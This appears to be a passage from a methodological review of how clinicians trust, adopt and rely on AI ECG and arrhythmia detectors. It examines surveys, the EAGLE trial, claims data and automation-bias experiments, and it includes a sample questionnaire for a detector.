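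Cut-offs can also change the headline result. The French band for high trust (61 to 100) is wider than either the low or the moderate band, so random answers would fall in it about 40% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold in advance from international guidelines on measuring trust, so there is no reason to suspect that they picked it to make the result look better. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers apply their own threshold.

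Table labels can also be misleading. A table from one French survey reports that 84.6% of respondents would adopt AI "if colleagues succeed", but that figure appears to combine the 25% whose adoption depended on colleagues' success with the 60% whose adoption depended on guidelines or evidence. A hospital that relied on the table might recruit enthusiastic colleagues as advocates when most of its staff were waiting for guidelines or evidence.

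Combining several items into one score requires evidence that they measure the same thing. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers to the items vary together, but a high alpha is not enough evidence by itself. In *Attitudes and perceptions toward artificial intelligence among practicing rheumatologists in Iraq*, eight items had an alpha of 0.84, which is normally considered good, but the researchers looked more closely and dropped two items that measured something else. Rand and colleagues did not test whether their ten statements measured the same thing, but they had less need to because they mostly analysed the statements separately.

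A validated scale is one that researchers have tested for these problems, ideally by checking that its scores predict what people do. A scale validated for one group may not be valid for another. Dean and colleagues used a validated questionnaire, but some of its statements were evidently written for patients. Physicians had to say whether they worried that "I may lose face-to-face cues and personal interactions with physicians". More than a third strongly agreed, and it is hard to know whether they were answering as doctors or imagining themselves as patients.

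Better instruments have recently appeared. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on a range of AI applications in two studies. They found it valid and reliable, and produced a shorter version for people who have to answer repeatedly. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a scale that scores trust and distrust separately. Its scores matched people's reliance on advice more closely than a general scale's did, but it was designed for the public. Reshetnikov, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire to Assess Attitudes*, validated a questionnaire for physicians about language models.

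None of the three was made for clinicians who read a detector's reports. The short form of the Trust in Automation Scale is probably the best available starting point, if researchers name the detector in every item. Even then, a higher score isn't always better. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, found no consensus on how much trust produces the best clinical decisions. Measures of behaviour would help, but they are less common. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied on self-report.

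### When a vendor pays for the survey

Philips' *Building trust in AI for cardiac care* (2025) reports that more than four in five cardiac care professionals were confident that AI could improve patient outcomes. Philips sells AI products for cardiac care and commissioned the survey, which ran from December 2024 to April 2025. According to the appendix of Philips' *Future Health Index 2025* (2025), the survey covered 1,926 health professionals of all kinds in 16 countries.

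The cardiology summary doesn't state how many respondents worked in cardiac care, and the precision of the result depends on that number. A result of 80% would have an interval of 63% to 90% with 30 cardiac professionals, or 75% to 84% with 300. The margins of error that Philips publishes for whole countries don't help much. The American sample had about 200 professionals in both 2025 and 2026, but the stated margin fell from 9.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so the change must come from the formula. Both margins also describe only the error that a random sample of that size would have.

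The trade website pharmaphorum, in *Survey reveals 'trust gap' in the value of AI to cardiology*, introduced the findings as cardiologists' views. But Philips had referred to "cardiac care professionals", and its definition of a healthcare professional includes nurses and technicians. Readers of the article would probably take the survey as stronger evidence about cardiologists than it is.

Philips has an obvious interest in favourable survey results. In 2022 it announced cardiology results alongside an invitation to see its AI-powered systems at a cardiology congress (Philips, 2022). Two years later, Philips' *2024 future health index insights reveal how cardiology leaders are tackling* (2024) called the survey the "largest independent survey of its kind", although Philips commissions it.

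Answers to a sponsored survey can still be accurate. Philips publishes its definitions and sample sizes for each country, as well as unwelcome results. In the 2026 edition, 66% of professionals were concerned about AI tools making errors and 60% about a lack of transparency. The company's interest is more visible in how it interprets the answers. The same report's foreword attributes slow progress to poor integration and states that "the constraint isn't the technology", despite the respondents' concerns about errors.

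The report also describes AI's benefits as measurable, but its evidence is clinicians' own accounts of them. Its figure of 132 hours saved per year is a reported median saving of three hours a week multiplied by 44 weeks, and nobody timed the work. The remedy is for an independent team to write the questions, hold the data and publish every answer, regardless of who funds the survey.

### What a checklist can fix

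Eysenbach introduced the Checklist for Reporting Results of Internet E-Surveys (CHERRIES) in *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys* (2004). Researchers who follow it describe whom they wanted to reach, how they recruited participants, what they told participants about the survey's length and purpose, and how they tested the questionnaire. They also state whether they used a convenience sample, which the checklist describes as most likely for a survey open to anyone.

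The checklist includes three rates. The view rate is the number of people who opened the survey divided by the number who visited the website. The participation rate is the number who agreed to take part divided by the number who saw the first page. The completion rate is the number who finished divided by the number who agreed. The original version had these fractions upside down, which Eysenbach later corrected. The rates are easy to confuse with a response rate. In Kansas, only 4.3% of those invited responded, but 394 of the 519 people who agreed to take part finished, a completion rate of 76%.

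Bouali and colleagues followed CHERRIES and did several things well. They published their protocol, tried the questionnaire on 20 people and had specialist groups review it. They set quotas so that every profession and type of hospital would be represented. Respondents had to confirm a code sent by email, which prevented anyone from answering twice. The researchers also compared people who finished the questionnaire with people who gave up, which is useful but leaves out those who never started. In Kansas the same comparison could show almost nothing, because 50 of the 125 people who gave up had answered no questions and the other 75 only the first two.

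The French team's volunteers were not a representative sample. About 6% of the country's cardiologists and cardiology trainees took part. The median age of all respondents was 37, which the researchers attribute to recruiting online. The email code may have put off some people who were less comfortable with technology. The quotas ensured variety but did not match the real proportions of each profession, and the researchers did not weight the answers to correct for this.

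Weighting the answers by profession is simple when each profession's true share is known. In the published counts, 24% of cardiologists used AI weekly, compared with 16% of allied-health professionals and 31% of everyone else, including eight AI developers, who all used it. If French cardiology employed two allied-health professionals for every cardiologist and nobody else, weighting the same answers would lower the overall figure from 24% to 19%. But weighting corrects only the mix of professions. If the nurses who answered were keener on AI than those who did not, giving their answers more weight would not correct that bias.

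CHERRIES therefore makes a survey's weaknesses visible but doesn't remove them. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Radiology in Saudi Arabia* similarly says that checking for duplicate answers improves the data but doesn't affect who chooses to respond.

### A questionnaire about one detector

A hospital that uses an arrhythmia detector can avoid most of these faults with little effort. It already knows who receives the detector's reports, so it can invite everyone who does to take the survey, send reminders and phone some of those who don't reply. With perhaps 40 people on the list, it should publish how many chose each answer rather than an average.

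The questions below concern DeepRhythmAI, the detector for multi-day recordings that Johnson and colleagues tested. They ask about recent events where possible, because people recall these more accurately than they predict future ones. Clinicians estimate separately how many AF and VT alarms are correct, which lets the hospital compare trust with accuracy. In Johnson and colleagues' study, about eight in ten AF alarms and three in ten VT alarms were correct, though the hospital should use figures from its own patients. In the question about a 72-year-old patient, half of the clinicians, chosen at random, see "an ECG technician" in place of "DeepRhythmAI". Any large difference between the two groups' answers would reflect their view of the software rather than of AF.

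The questionnaire should open with a definition: "DeepRhythmAI is the software that labels heart rhythms in your patients' multi-day ECG recordings. Please answer about this software only."

| Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|
| In the past four weeks, how many DeepRhythmAI reports did you receive? | None; 1–5; 6–20; more than 20; I can't tell which reports come from it |
| Of the last ten you received, how many did you open? | 0 to 10; fewer than ten received |
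| When a report lists AF, how often do you read the ECG strip before deciding on treatment? | Never; rarely; about half the time; usually; always; no such report yet |
| When a report lists VT, how often do you read the strip before deciding what to do? | The same six answers |
| Out of ten AF alarms from DeepRhythmAI, how many do you think are correct? And out of ten VT alarms? | 0 to 10 for each; don't know |
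| DeepRhythmAI reports a six-hour episode of AF in a 72-year-old with hypertension and no symptoms. What would you do first? | Start a blood thinner; read the strip; order another recording; nothing; something else (please describe) |
| Does DeepRhythmAI make your work on these recordings quicker or slower? | Much quicker; slightly quicker; no different; slightly slower; much slower |
| If the choice were yours, would the hospital keep DeepRhythmAI or return to its previous service? | Keep it; return to the previous service; no preference |
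| What was wrong with the last report you disagreed with? | Free text; I haven't disagreed with one |

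## Do clinicians who favour a tool go on to use it?

A cardiologist can say in a questionnaire how many of a detector's last ten reports she opened, but her answer can be confirmed only from the software's log. Few studies of AI use both. Psychologists have often made a similar comparison for other clinical tasks, by asking health professionals what they intend to do and later measuring what they did.

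Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2008), in *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours*, pooled studies comparing what healthcare professionals intended to do with what they did. The average correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If intention and behaviour both follow bell curves, about 65% of clinicians with stronger-than-average intentions to do a task would also do it more often than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was no higher for other people in Yang, Li and Liu's *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025), which found 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising.

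Godin and colleagues reviewed psychological models that predict professionals' behaviour from their intentions and factors such as confidence. These models explained 44% of the variation in behaviour when professionals reported it themselves, but only 13% when researchers measured it independently. Some of that difference arose because the measure of behaviour did not match the intention. For example, one study asked nurses whether they intended to support women in labour, then measured how long the labour lasted.

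A study of 120 American nurses allows a more direct comparison because it measured hand hygiene by both self-report and observation. According to Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006), in *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, the nurses' intention to follow hand-hygiene rules had a correlation of 0.39 with how often they said they followed them, and 0.09 with what observers recorded. A survey that asks about both readiness and use could therefore find a link between them even if readiness were almost unrelated to the use recorded in the software's logs.

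These figures come from tasks such as hand washing, prescribing and advising patients. Godin and colleagues found five studies that explained clinicians' intention to accept a technology, but none of the studies that then measured behaviour was about technology. For AI-ECG, the best evidence comes from a trial that recorded what clinicians did after an alert.

### What happened after 692 alerts

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which ran at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from August 2019 to March 2020. The trial's AI-ECG software screened for a low ejection fraction rather than arrhythmias. A low ejection fraction means that the left ventricle pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive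 the AI's results or to provide usual care. The software analysed routine ECGs from 22,641 adults across both groups and flagged 6% of them. For flagged patients in the group that received results, an email advised the clinician to consider an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the ejection fraction.

| Outcome | Clinicians received AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
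| New diagnosis within 90 days, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 49.6% (343 of 692) | 38.1% (253 of 664) |

The alerts led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Other trials have since found an effect of similar size. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combined EAGLE with trials in Taiwan and Nigeria and found 36% more new diagnoses when clinicians received the AI results.

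Half of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram when their clinicians were alerted, but this overstates how often clinicians acted on the alert, because 38% of flagged patients in the usual-care group also had one without any alert. The alert led to scans for about 12 of every 100 flagged patients, or one in five of the 62 who would otherwise have gone without. The effect was larger among outpatients. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives outpatient scan rates of 49.2% with the alert and 30.5% without it, so the alert led to scans for about 27% of the outpatients who would otherwise have had none.

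Only about 80 of the 343 scans were due to the alerts, but a hospital that installed the same software without a comparison group would probably credit it with all of them. The alerts may lead to fewer extra scans in routine care, because the researchers sent reminders to clinicians who neither ordered a scan nor explained why not.

How much clinicians appear to use a tool also depends on what researchers count. In a later trial on hospital wards, clinicians responded to alerts mainly by asking cardiologists for advice, and the number of echocardiograms did not rise, according to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. Counting only echocardiograms would have suggested that clinicians ignored the software.

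### Who followed the advice?

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, compared "high adopters" with "low adopters" among 165 clinicians assigned to receive EAGLE's alerts. Clinicians counted as high adopters if they ordered an echocardiogram at least 64.3% of the time when the software recommended one, according to the trade publication Cardiovascular Business. Forty-one clinicians, a quarter of the total, met that threshold.

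High adopters diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for low adopters. A higher rate is to be expected, because clinicians need a scan to confirm the diagnosis, and the researchers defined high adopters as those who ordered the most scans. The published odds ratio is 1.62, whereas the two percentages alone give about 2.5. The researchers presumably adjusted for differences between the two groups, which would mean that the high adopters' patients were also somewhat more likely to be diagnosed for other reasons.

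In Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more likely than physicians to be high adopters, and family medicine clinicians were more likely than internists. High adopters also tended to have less complex patients. Age, sex, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference. The result for age fits the weak and inconsistent evidence in the surveys of cardiologists.

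Mayo Clinic's announcement describes the high adopters as "less experienced in dealing with complex patients", which makes adoption sound like a sign of inexperience. Rushlow and colleagues' summary says only that the high adopters' patients were less complex. The difference matters because an echocardiogram may do little for a patient who is dying of something else, so a clinician with many such patients could have a low adoption rate because of good judgement. Mayo Clinic also holds a patent on the technology and has a financial interest in its adoption, which is a further reason to be careful about treating a high rate as the right one.

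Chance must also have played a large part in which clinicians were labelled high adopters, so the label is very weak evidence about any one clinician. The 692 flagged patients average about four per clinician, and a clinician with four alerts had to order at least three scans to qualify. If every clinician had received four alerts and had a 50% chance of ordering a scan each time, 31% would have qualified, more than the 25% who actually did. However, some clinicians received more than four alerts, and the differences by profession and specialty suggest that the groups were not purely random.

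### The same views from both ends

In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined whether clinicians who followed the tool's advice most talked about it differently from those who followed it least, as would be expected if attitudes drove use. They chose the five care teams that had most often ordered the recommended echocardiograms and the five that had done so least often. They spoke to 29 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from these teams in seven focus groups and five individual interviews.

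Neither the two interviewers nor the people they interviewed knew which group each team was in. An interviewer who knew that a team had ignored the alerts might have pressed its members for complaints. The researchers who sorted the transcripts into themes learned the groupings only after they had finished.

Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences in themes between the teams that followed the tool's advice and those that didn't. Some clinicians thought the tool could improve care, while others considered it unnecessary or too expensive, but these opinions would have been little help in predicting which teams would act on the alerts.

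The study is nevertheless weak evidence that attitudes don't matter. Only ten of the participants with recorded details came from low-adherence teams, and 17 came from high-adherence ones. Comparing themes can also miss large differences in how common a view is. If 60% of clinicians in low-adherence teams and 20% in high-adherence teams worried about the cost of scans, and everyone voiced their worries, the chance of at least one person mentioning cost would be nearly 100% among the ten and 98% among the 17. Cost would probably appear as a theme in both groups, even though the worry was three times as common in one. A short questionnaire with numbered answers would have been much better at detecting such a difference.

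The teams may not have differed much in how readily they followed alerts. If about 60 teams received alerts, each had roughly a dozen. With a 50% chance of a scan after every alert, luck alone would have led four or five teams to follow at least nine of 12 alerts, and another four or five to follow three or fewer. The five highest and five lowest teams could therefore have been much like the rest. The focus groups began in December 2019, but the trial collected ECGs until March 2020, so the researchers probably had even fewer alerts per team when they chose the teams.

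The interviews also took place after the clinicians had used the tool, so their experience with it may have shaped the attitudes they reported. A clinician may have decided that she never liked the software after ignoring several of its alerts, or become a supporter after an alert led her to find a weak heart. To test whether attitudes predict use, researchers have to ask clinicians about their attitudes before they start using the tool.

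### An email, a phone call and somebody else's ECG

The focus groups are better evidence about what made the advice hard to follow. Most of the obstacles had little to do with clinicians' trust in the model.

In EAGLE, alerts arrived by email, outside the patient's record, because of security rules, regulation and technical barriers. A fuller report was available in the record, but clinicians rarely opened it after the email, and some could not remember where to find it. If the researchers had measured use by how often clinicians opened the report, EAGLE would have looked like a failure, even though the emails changed what happened to patients. Reminders caused clinicians to lose track of which alerts they had already dealt with.

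The alerts were also poorly timed. One clinician explained that an alert during an appointment would have been easy to act on, but at any other time it meant "an extra half an hour phone call". Clinicians also had to tell patients who felt well that a computer suspected heart failure. One participant imagined a patient asking why such a good doctor had missed it.

Responsibility for acting on the results was also unclear. The software sent every result to the patient's primary care clinician, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG. Some clinicians did not know whether they were supposed to act, and others found that a cardiologist was already treating the patient. One clinician who received several alerts about people with known heart disease described having "started almost disregarding" them. Experience with the tool reduced this clinician's use of it, which a survey before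 the trial could not have predicted.

Managers had introduced the tool so enthusiastically that clinicians expected more alerts than they received and were disappointed. By the time alerts came, many clinicians had forgotten the instructions, and some had never had time to read the training packet.

A larger trial was designed to fix several of these problems. Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues (2025), in *A multicenter pragmatic implementation study of AI-ECG-based clinical decision support software*, describe a newer version of the model, which shows an alert when a clinician opens the patient's chart. They planned to recruit about 790 primary care clinicians and cardiologists in five American health systems, survey them before and after the trial, and log their use of the software. They could then have compared each clinician's earlier opinions with their later use.

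The registry entry from Anumana, which makes the software, is titled *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*. It lists the trial as terminated with 11,610 patients, about a third of the planned 32,000 encounters, and gives no reason. BiotechHunter's entry of the same name dates the trial's end to May 2025. Even at full size, the trial would have covered about 40 encounters per clinician. At the model's stated specificity of 83.6%, that implies around seven alerts for each clinician who received them, which is enough to compare large groups but too few to classify individual clinicians reliably.

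### What "over 80% use AI" means

Surveys report much higher use than EAGLE might suggest, mainly because they count other kinds of AI. The AMA surveyed 1,692 American physicians in all specialties in January and February 2026, and stated in its summary that over 80% use AI professionally. The exact figure, 81%, combines 72% who had brought at least one kind of AI into their practice with 9% who were unsure which kinds their practice offered, some of whom may use none.

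The 72% is still a large increase from 48% in 2024, though the list of uses also grew from 15 to 17. Most of the common uses involve reading or writing text.

| AI use that physicians reported | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
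| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Physicians' use of AI for assistive diagnosis, the category that would include an arrhythmia detector, rose by five percentage points, while use for research summaries rose by 26. The 17% figure for assistive diagnosis covers every specialty and every kind of diagnostic software, so the share of physicians who knowingly use AI-ECG must be smaller. A physician who asks a chatbot to summarise a guideline can check the summary against the original before it affects a patient's care, so her use of the chatbot is poor evidence that she would start a patient on a blood thinner because a detector reported AF.

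In the same survey, 45% of physicians who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their work said they already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17% because it excludes physicians who considered assistive diagnosis irrelevant. The AMA could check how many of these expectations came true by asking the same kind of physician in its next survey, though it would still be relying on physicians' own accounts.

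Self-reports from cardiology also cover a mixture of tools, as with the 23% of French professionals who reported using AI weekly. People can favour AI-ECG without having had a chance to use it. All 25 members of a Dutch expert panel were open to it, but only one had used it.

### Easy to use, but three-quarters unscreened

Screening programmes keep better records of how much rhythm tools are used. In one programme in the southern Netherlands, nurses in general practices used a handheld single-lead ECG device to look for atrial fibrillation. By the time of an evaluation published in 2022, they had done 16,682 screenings in an eligible population of 64,000. If nobody was screened twice, they had screened 26% of eligible people.

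The nurses liked the device. The 74 who completed a questionnaire rated its ease of use 4.58 on average, apparently out of 5, and patients' satisfaction 4.22. They gave lower ratings to the time available (3.20) and the feedback they received (2.15). More than half (54%) mentioned a lack of coordination, and 32% a lack of suitable policy. The evaluation recommended an overall project leader and a GP in each practice to coordinate the screening.

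The programme's records don't link each nurse's opinion of the device to the number of people they screened, so we can't tell whether the nurses who liked it most screened more. Some patients may also have declined screening or never visited the practice. But a poor opinion of the device is unlikely to explain the low coverage. Ease of use, one of the two core beliefs in the Technology Acceptance Model, was evidently not enough to get most eligible patients screened.

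The benefit of each recording may also have seemed small. The programme found 100 new cases of AF, about one for every 167 screenings. A nurse who screened three people a week would have found a case roughly once a year, which gives her little encouragement to continue when she is short of time and rarely hears what happened to the patients.

### What insurance claims count

Insurance claims also record use without relying on clinicians' memories. In the United States, hospitals submit a billing code to be paid for an AI-ECG analysis. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis of Medicare claims by the consultancy Manatt, reports that the number of people who received any AI service with its own billing code rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023.

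Almost 40,000 people received an AI-ECG analysis for cardiac dysfunction, although its billing code took effect only in January 2023. Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial was probably responsible for this apparently rapid adoption. The rate of AI-enabled care was nearly 13,000 per million beneficiaries in Minnesota, where Mayo is based, and 136 per million in Vermont. A national total can therefore mostly reflect one organisation's research, and is weak evidence of how willing clinicians elsewhere are to use a tool.

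Privately insured patients received far less of this care. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* that 8,272 of about 16 million adults, or roughly one in 1,900, had AI software billed to their insurance between 2018 and 2023. Three-quarters of the services used one type of software, which estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from CT scans.

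Both analyses end in 2023. Medicare set a national price of $128.90 for AI-ECG analysis from January 2025, according to a company announcement reported by Medical Economics (2025). Before that, regional contractors decided the price. More hospitals now have a financial reason to use AI-ECG analysis, so use in 2026 is probably higher than the old totals suggest. But a rise in claims after the price change would tell us more about hospitals' finances than about clinicians' trust.

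Insurance claims are an even poorer guide to the use of arrhythmia detectors. The codes that Zhang and colleagues searched for include AI-ECG for low ejection fraction but none for arrhythmia detection, and they acknowledge that claims can miss software built into a device. When a monitoring company runs a detector on a patch recording, the bill may list only the monitoring. Even a claim for the analysis itself doesn't show that a clinician opened the result.

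A monitoring company's logs would be much more informative. They could show how many reports each clinician opened, how soon, and whether she looked at the strip. If the company also surveyed its users, it could directly measure how clinicians' opinions of a detector correlate with their use of it, with hundreds of reports per clinician instead of EAGLE's four alerts.

### Used without being liked

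Some clinicians also use a tool they distrust. Most of the British clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed distrusted the interpretation that ECG machines print. Such interpretation is now a standard function of ECG equipment, and their hospitals had chosen to use it. Some of these clinicians still checked their own reading against it.

The software's printed diagnosis can affect care despite its poor reputation, as it did when Swedish physicians accepted false AF and flutter labels. But those physicians were different people from the British interviewees, so their records don't prove that any clinician relied on software they had personally called dangerous.

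A likely reason for the contrast with EAGLE is the effort each tool requires. After an EAGLE email, a clinician had to find the patient's record, decide whether she was responsible for following up, make a phone call and order a scan. If she did nothing, the advice had no effect. A conventional ECG machine puts its interpretation on the page, and a physician who disagrees has to do extra work to correct it. Clinicians could therefore use the machine's interpretations more than EAGLE's advice, even if they liked EAGLE and disliked the machine's interpretations.

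No trial has tested this by offering the same detector in both ways to randomly chosen clinicians. If the explanation is right, clinicians' attitudes should matter most for tools they have to seek out, such as a report in a separate portal. When the output appears in every chart, nearly all clinicians will see it, and their trust in it will affect how carefully they check it.

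## What do clinicians do with the output once they see it?

A clinician can follow or reject a detector's output, and either choice can be a mistake. The table shows what can happen after an AF alarm.

| | The clinician follows the alarm | The clinician rejects the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is right | She treats real AF (appropriate reliance) | She dismisses real AF (under-reliance) |
| The alarm is wrong | She treats AF that the patient doesn't have (over-reliance) | She dismisses a false alarm (appropriate rejection) |

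*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance on AI as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. This is hard to measure because a clinician can agree with an output without being influenced by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when, for example, she had already diagnosed AF before the detector reported it. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a clinician would have decided without the output.

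### Seven electrophysiologists in Copenhagen

*Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (Matthiesen, 2021) describes a simulation at Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital that remotely monitors more than 4,000 patients with implanted heart devices. Clinicians had helped design the tool, which was not yet in clinical use. It predicted arrhythmias rather than detecting them, using a patient's ICD data to estimate the risk of VT or VF in the next 30 days. It showed the risk as a percentage, raised an alarm above 28%, and listed up to five factors that most increased or reduced the risk.

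Seven electrophysiologists each judged five past cases. They read the patient's history and ICD data, decided what to do, and explained why. They then received the tool's output on paper and answered questions about its effect.

In 34 of the 35 judgements, the doctor said that the tool had not changed the decision. But doctors agreed in 23 judgements that it had supported their decision-making, and disagreed in eight. The one changed decision concerned a 63-year-old man with an implanted heart pump, whose estimated risk was 58.6%.

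The doctors' opinion of the tool depended on the case. Six of the seven felt supported by it in each of two cases where the ICD had delivered a shock for a ventricular arrhythmia. Only three or four did in the two cases where the main problem was AF, which the tool doesn't predict. Four felt supported in the case of a man with a heart pump. One doctor noticed that the man's ICD had a new setting that made it "sense everything", so the tool's input was misleading.

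### What "support" meant

Several of the doctors felt supported by the tool because it reassured them. One was glad it had reacted to the same details she had noticed. Another thought its agreement could help persuade colleagues to perform a procedure. The tool could have caught something the doctors had missed, but it used the same ICD data they had just read, so its agreement added less evidence than a new test would have.

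Support could also mean help deciding whom to treat first. ICD transmissions arrive in what one doctor called "almost an unsorted list", and he expected staff to start with the high-risk patients on busy days. Another said the 58.6% prediction might make him "react a little more aggressively" in finding the patient an early appointment. In both examples the tool could affect when a patient is treated, even if the doctor would have chosen the same treatment without it, and doctors asked only whether the tool changed their decisions could easily leave this out.

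Some of the doctors also thought the tool would let them delegate. One imagined a technician calling in a patient based on the output, without a doctor looking at the transmission. Another expected to check everything for two months and said that "in month 3, I will look at the output alone". Delegation would probably save the most time, but it is also the riskiest kind of support, because the doctor may never make her own judgement, as she would have done before turning to the tool for reassurance.

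Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and reliance overlook some of the ways clinicians use AI successfully. The Copenhagen answers are a good example. Researchers can measure these other benefits too, for instance by checking whether clinicians see high-risk patients sooner, but the simulation recorded only opinions about them. In 18 of the 35 judgements, the doctors agreed that the tool could help them decide faster, but they had already decided before seeing its output.

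### Five correct predictions

All five outputs in the simulation were correct. The two patients with alarms went on to have VT or VF within 30 days, and the three without alarms did not. No doctor had the chance to follow a wrong prediction, so the simulation could not test for over-reliance.

In earlier testing, 67% of the tool's alarms and 97% of its all-clear results were correct. If the researchers had picked two alarms and three all-clears at random, they would have had about a 59% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.67² × 0.97³). Including a false alarm on purpose would have been better still.

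The cases also left little room for the tool to change anything. The doctors already planned to contact the patient in all 35 judgements, so an alarm could not have led to any extra calls. A low risk estimate could have led them to drop a call but never did, which was probably sensible in at least one case because the patient had just received a shock.

The 35 answers came from only seven doctors, and a doctor who likes the tool in one case may well like it in the next. If all 35 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the share of judgements the tool supported would be 49% to 79%. If each doctor's five answers were one opinion, it would be 31% to 89%. The true uncertainty lies between these, and neither interval accounts for the doctors being a convenience sample. One of the data scientists who developed the tool also helped run the sessions, which may have made the doctors more polite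 about it.

Doctors in the simulation were handed the prediction on paper, which is much easier to use than software. Several said their use of the tool would depend on easy access, which the printout guaranteed. The simulation is therefore useful for showing how experts think a correct prediction might help them, but it is poor evidence of whether they would look for the prediction on a busy day or notice if it were wrong.

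### Forty GPs and two software errors

In a Norwegian study, *High Diagnostic Accuracy of Long-Term Electrocardiogram Interpretation by General Practitioners*, Jortveit, Boskovic and colleagues (2024) asked 40 GPs to read ten recordings from a patch called ECG247 between October 2022 and May 2023. Half of the recordings lasted more than 120 hours. The GPs could see the system's automatic interpretations, as they would in practice, and some of these were wrong. Thirty-three of the GPs had used the system before.

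The GPs were right 89% of the time about whether a recording contained an arrhythmia, and the software was right about nine of the ten recordings. The published counts imply that the GPs were about 96% accurate on those nine. The tenth recording was normal, but the software reported a short run of VT, and no more than nine of the 40 GPs (23%) judged it correctly.

The GPs rarely corrected the software's false VT, but most of them did not repeat its second error. In that case, the software reported AF in a recording that contained only supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles. Jortveit and colleagues conclude that the GPs rarely corrected the software's errors, but this is true only of the false VT.

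| What the software reported | Correct? | GPs who reported the same |
|---|---|---|
| AF or flutter, in three recordings | Yes | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| AF, in one recording | No | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| VT, in one recording | Yes | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| VT, in one recording | No | 31 of 40 (78%) |

The GPs agreed with correct AF and VT labels equally often, but they were good at recognising a false AF label and poor at recognising a false VT label. This may be because GPs see AF far more often than VT. They may also have thought it safer to report a dangerous rhythm that wasn't there than to miss one that was. There was only one false label of each kind, so the difference could equally be due to the particular recordings.

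The study also had no group of GPs who read the recordings without the software, so some of the 31 might have mistaken the normal recording for VT anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how to distinguish copying from independent error. It also counted how often physicians who had not seen the AI's output gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Agreement beyond that level among physicians who had seen the output suggests copying, although the difference in that study was too uncertain to be conclusive.

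Other features of the Norwegian study also make its results hard to generalise. The GPs were volunteers, recruited through closed social media groups and by colleagues, and the researchers chose the recordings. The GPs had no information about the patients. A GP who knew that a patient was young and healthy might have examined the VT more closely. Nobody recorded how long the GPs spent on each reading.

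### Experiments with deliberately wrong diagnoses

The clearest evidence of automation bias in ECG reading comes from an experiment with conventional-style printed diagnoses. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) recruited 30 junior doctors at a hospital in Brno, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties such as oncology. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, about four weeks apart. In one round the ECGs had no diagnosis attached. In another, each ECG came with one proposed diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately made half of these wrong.

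| | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct diagnoses | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with wrong diagnoses | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 58.9 | 45.2 |

The last row is a simple measure of how much doctors' acceptance of a diagnosis depended on whether it was correct. A doctor who accepted everything or rejected everything would score zero. The cardiology trainees scored higher, almost entirely because they accepted fewer wrong diagnoses. However, the difference in accepting wrong diagnoses could have been due to chance.

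*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reports that wrong machine diagnoses reduced accuracy by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. The paper appears to be a second analysis of the same 9,000 readings, so it doesn't count as a replication. Wrong machine diagnoses also lowered doctors' confidence in their own correct readings. Cardiology trainees who read an ECG correctly rated their confidence at 8.4 out of 10 when the machine's diagnosis was correct and 7.8 when it was wrong.

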